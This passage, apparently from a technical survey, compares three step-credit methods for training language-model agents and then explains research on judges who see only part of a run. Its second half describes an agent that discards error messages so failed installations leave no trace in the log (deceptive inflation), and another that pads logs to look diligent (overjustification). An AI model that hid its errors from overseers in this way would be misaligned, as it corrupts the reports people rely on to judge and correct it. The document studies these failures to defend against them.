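Three methods from the second half of 2026 avoid restarts. All three use a program, instead of human preferences, to check the answer or the completed task. The score of the run is therefore known, and only the credit for each turn has to be inferred. With human comparisons, both have to be inferred. Good results from these methods are therefore not evidence about how people judge.

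Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure whether each turn makes the correct answer easier to predict. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model calculates the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. Let $d_k$ be the negative of this number after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. It measures how far the model is from knowing the answer, and the credit for the next call is

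$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

If the distance goes from 4 to 2, stays at 2 and then falls to 1, the three calls get rewards of 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The total is $\ln(4/1) = 1.39$ however many useless searches come in between, so the agent gains nothing by adding them.

But a search may only find a link, and the evidence appears when the agent opens it. Tao and colleagues therefore average each turn's credit with that of the next two, giving later turns less weight. In the example, the credits become 0.47, 0.31 and 0.69. The useless second call now gets some credit, and the total is no longer 1.39. Even the original credits add up to the run's progress, not its success score, so they give the agent a second goal. Tao and colleagues keep the success score as the main signal.

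The method's results depend on how many turns ahead it looks. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 30.0 without the extra credit, 35.6 with the best setting, and 28.9 when the method looked too many turns ahead. Each score comes from a single training run. The method also needs a short, known answer, so it can't be used for most of the tasks that developers use human judges for.

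*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) bases an action's credit on how the result changes the likelihood the model assigns to that action. The model first scores how likely the action was given only the information available at the time, then scores it again with the run's final observation added to the prompt. Suppose the second score is twice the first for one action and unchanged for two others. The ratios are 2, 1 and 1, and dividing by their average gives weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The method multiplies the discounted final reward by these weights, then compares each action with others taken from the same observed state.

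Chakrabarti and Indurthi state that this weighting doesn't generally preserve the sum of the discounted returns. They also describe the weights as measuring relevance, not cause. If the final reward is 0, every weighted return is also 0, so a group of runs that all fail provides no information about which actions were useful.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 1 December 2026) presents DM-PRM, a method that uses another model to assign credit to each step of a run. It sends the run's log to a commercial system that answers yes/no questions with probabilities, and asks whether each step made progress towards the task. A step's credit is its probability minus the average for comparable steps, with the difference divided by the spread. This works even when every run in a group fails, as happened in 14 of the first 16 groups on WebShop, a simulated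 online shop.

Fan and colleagues say that their credit can change which policy the agent learns, and they saw this happen on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases got low scores and its searches high ones, and the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Comparing purchases only with other purchases fixed the problem. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, they also tried a simple rule that credited any valid step with a new effect. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, and it succeeded in 11% of episodes, compared with 37% for GRPO alone and 72% with the decision model at the same stage.

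The next table compares GRPO with each method, using the percentages given in its own paper:

| Method and test | Agent's parameters | GRPO | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, BrowseComp-Plus | 4 billion | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| TRACE, BrowseComp-Plus | 30 billion | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| RELACE, ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 77.9 | 96.4 |
| RELACE, WebShop | 1.5 billion | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| DM-PRM, ALFWorld (familiar rooms) | 1.5 billion | 66.3 | 90.0 |
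| DM-PRM, WebShop | 1.5 billion | 59.1 | 72.2 |

The results can't be compared between papers. RELACE and DM-PRM used the same small model, but their figures for plain GRPO differ by about 12 points on both tests. On WebShop, DM-PRM's final score was barely above the one Chakrabarti and Indurthi list for GRPO alone. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took that figure from an earlier paper, whereas Fan and colleagues trained their own GRPO agents, so the gains from DM-PRM are better controlled. Still, two games and one small model don't justify the title's claim that the problem has been solved.

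A developer with human comparisons of agent runs could use parts of these methods. A reward model's score for the run could replace the success check in RELACE, and DM-PRM's question does not require a correct answer. These papers don't show that the resulting credit would match what the judges cared about.

### When the judge sees only part of the run

The robot's reward model failed because the judge knew about the key but the recorded state left it out. With agents, the judge may be the one who lacks information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package from Nvidia. The judge sees only the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

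Suppose a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. A judge who sees nothing about CUDA in the log doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, they value the log at $0.2 \times (-5) = -1$. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that 95% of the time the judge prefers this log to one that shows a failure. The judge would have to be more than 80% sure that the agent hid a failure to prefer the log that shows one.

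Lang and colleagues' general model works the same way. The judge forms a belief $B(\tau \mid o)$ about which trajectory $\tau$ lies behind the observations $o$, and judges by the expected return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_\tau B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau).$$

A system that assumes the judge saw everything will learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. In the example, it learns that a hidden failure is worth −1 and a visible one −4, so the agent learns to hide its errors. More data of the same kind does not help, because the judge answers consistently. DPO has the same problem, since it fits the same choices without a separate reward model.

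Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes the judge overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and so looks better. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to keep the judge from underestimating its work. In their example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and a successful installation normally produces no message. A suspicious judge takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to print a long log, even though the judge would rather not read one.

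They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the learned reward leads to the wrong policy. More exactly, a policy that is best under the learned return but not under the true one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best under the true return but not the learned one.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the system knew what the judge believes, an unlimited number of the judge's choices would determine the true return up to a constant and a remainder they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the return that can be written as a sum of state rewards and that average to zero, under the judge's beliefs, for every possible observation.

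The ambiguity is serious in the CUDA example, where a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent discarded error messages. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely and their average reward is 6, the reward could be 6 for both, or 2 for an ordinary success and 10 for one with discarded messages. The judge would make the same choices either way, but the second set of rewards would teach the agent to discard error messages, even with a perfect model of the judge.

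The NumPy example has no ambiguity because of the additive assumption, which says that the return is a sum of state rewards. Some changes to the return would leave the judge's choices the same, but none of the changed returns can be written as such a sum, so only the true return remains. If the true return weren't such a sum, this argument would not rule out those changes.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated judges whose beliefs they knew. The standard method did not find the best policy in any of the four settings they report. A version that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the theory predicted some ambiguity there. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return.

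Real judges' beliefs are much harder to specify, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the judge's expectations about features that affect the reward. Other options are to combine many cheap judgements of partial logs with a few expensive ones based on full information, or to let judges question the agent about what they can't see, which requires a way to get truthful answers.

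For software installation, a simpler solution is to run a program that tests whether CUDA works and give the judge the result. Replacing the person with a model that reads the same log would not be enough. DM-PRM's decision model also sees only the log, and although the last line shows whether the run succeeded, the model could still give a good score to a step that concealed an error.
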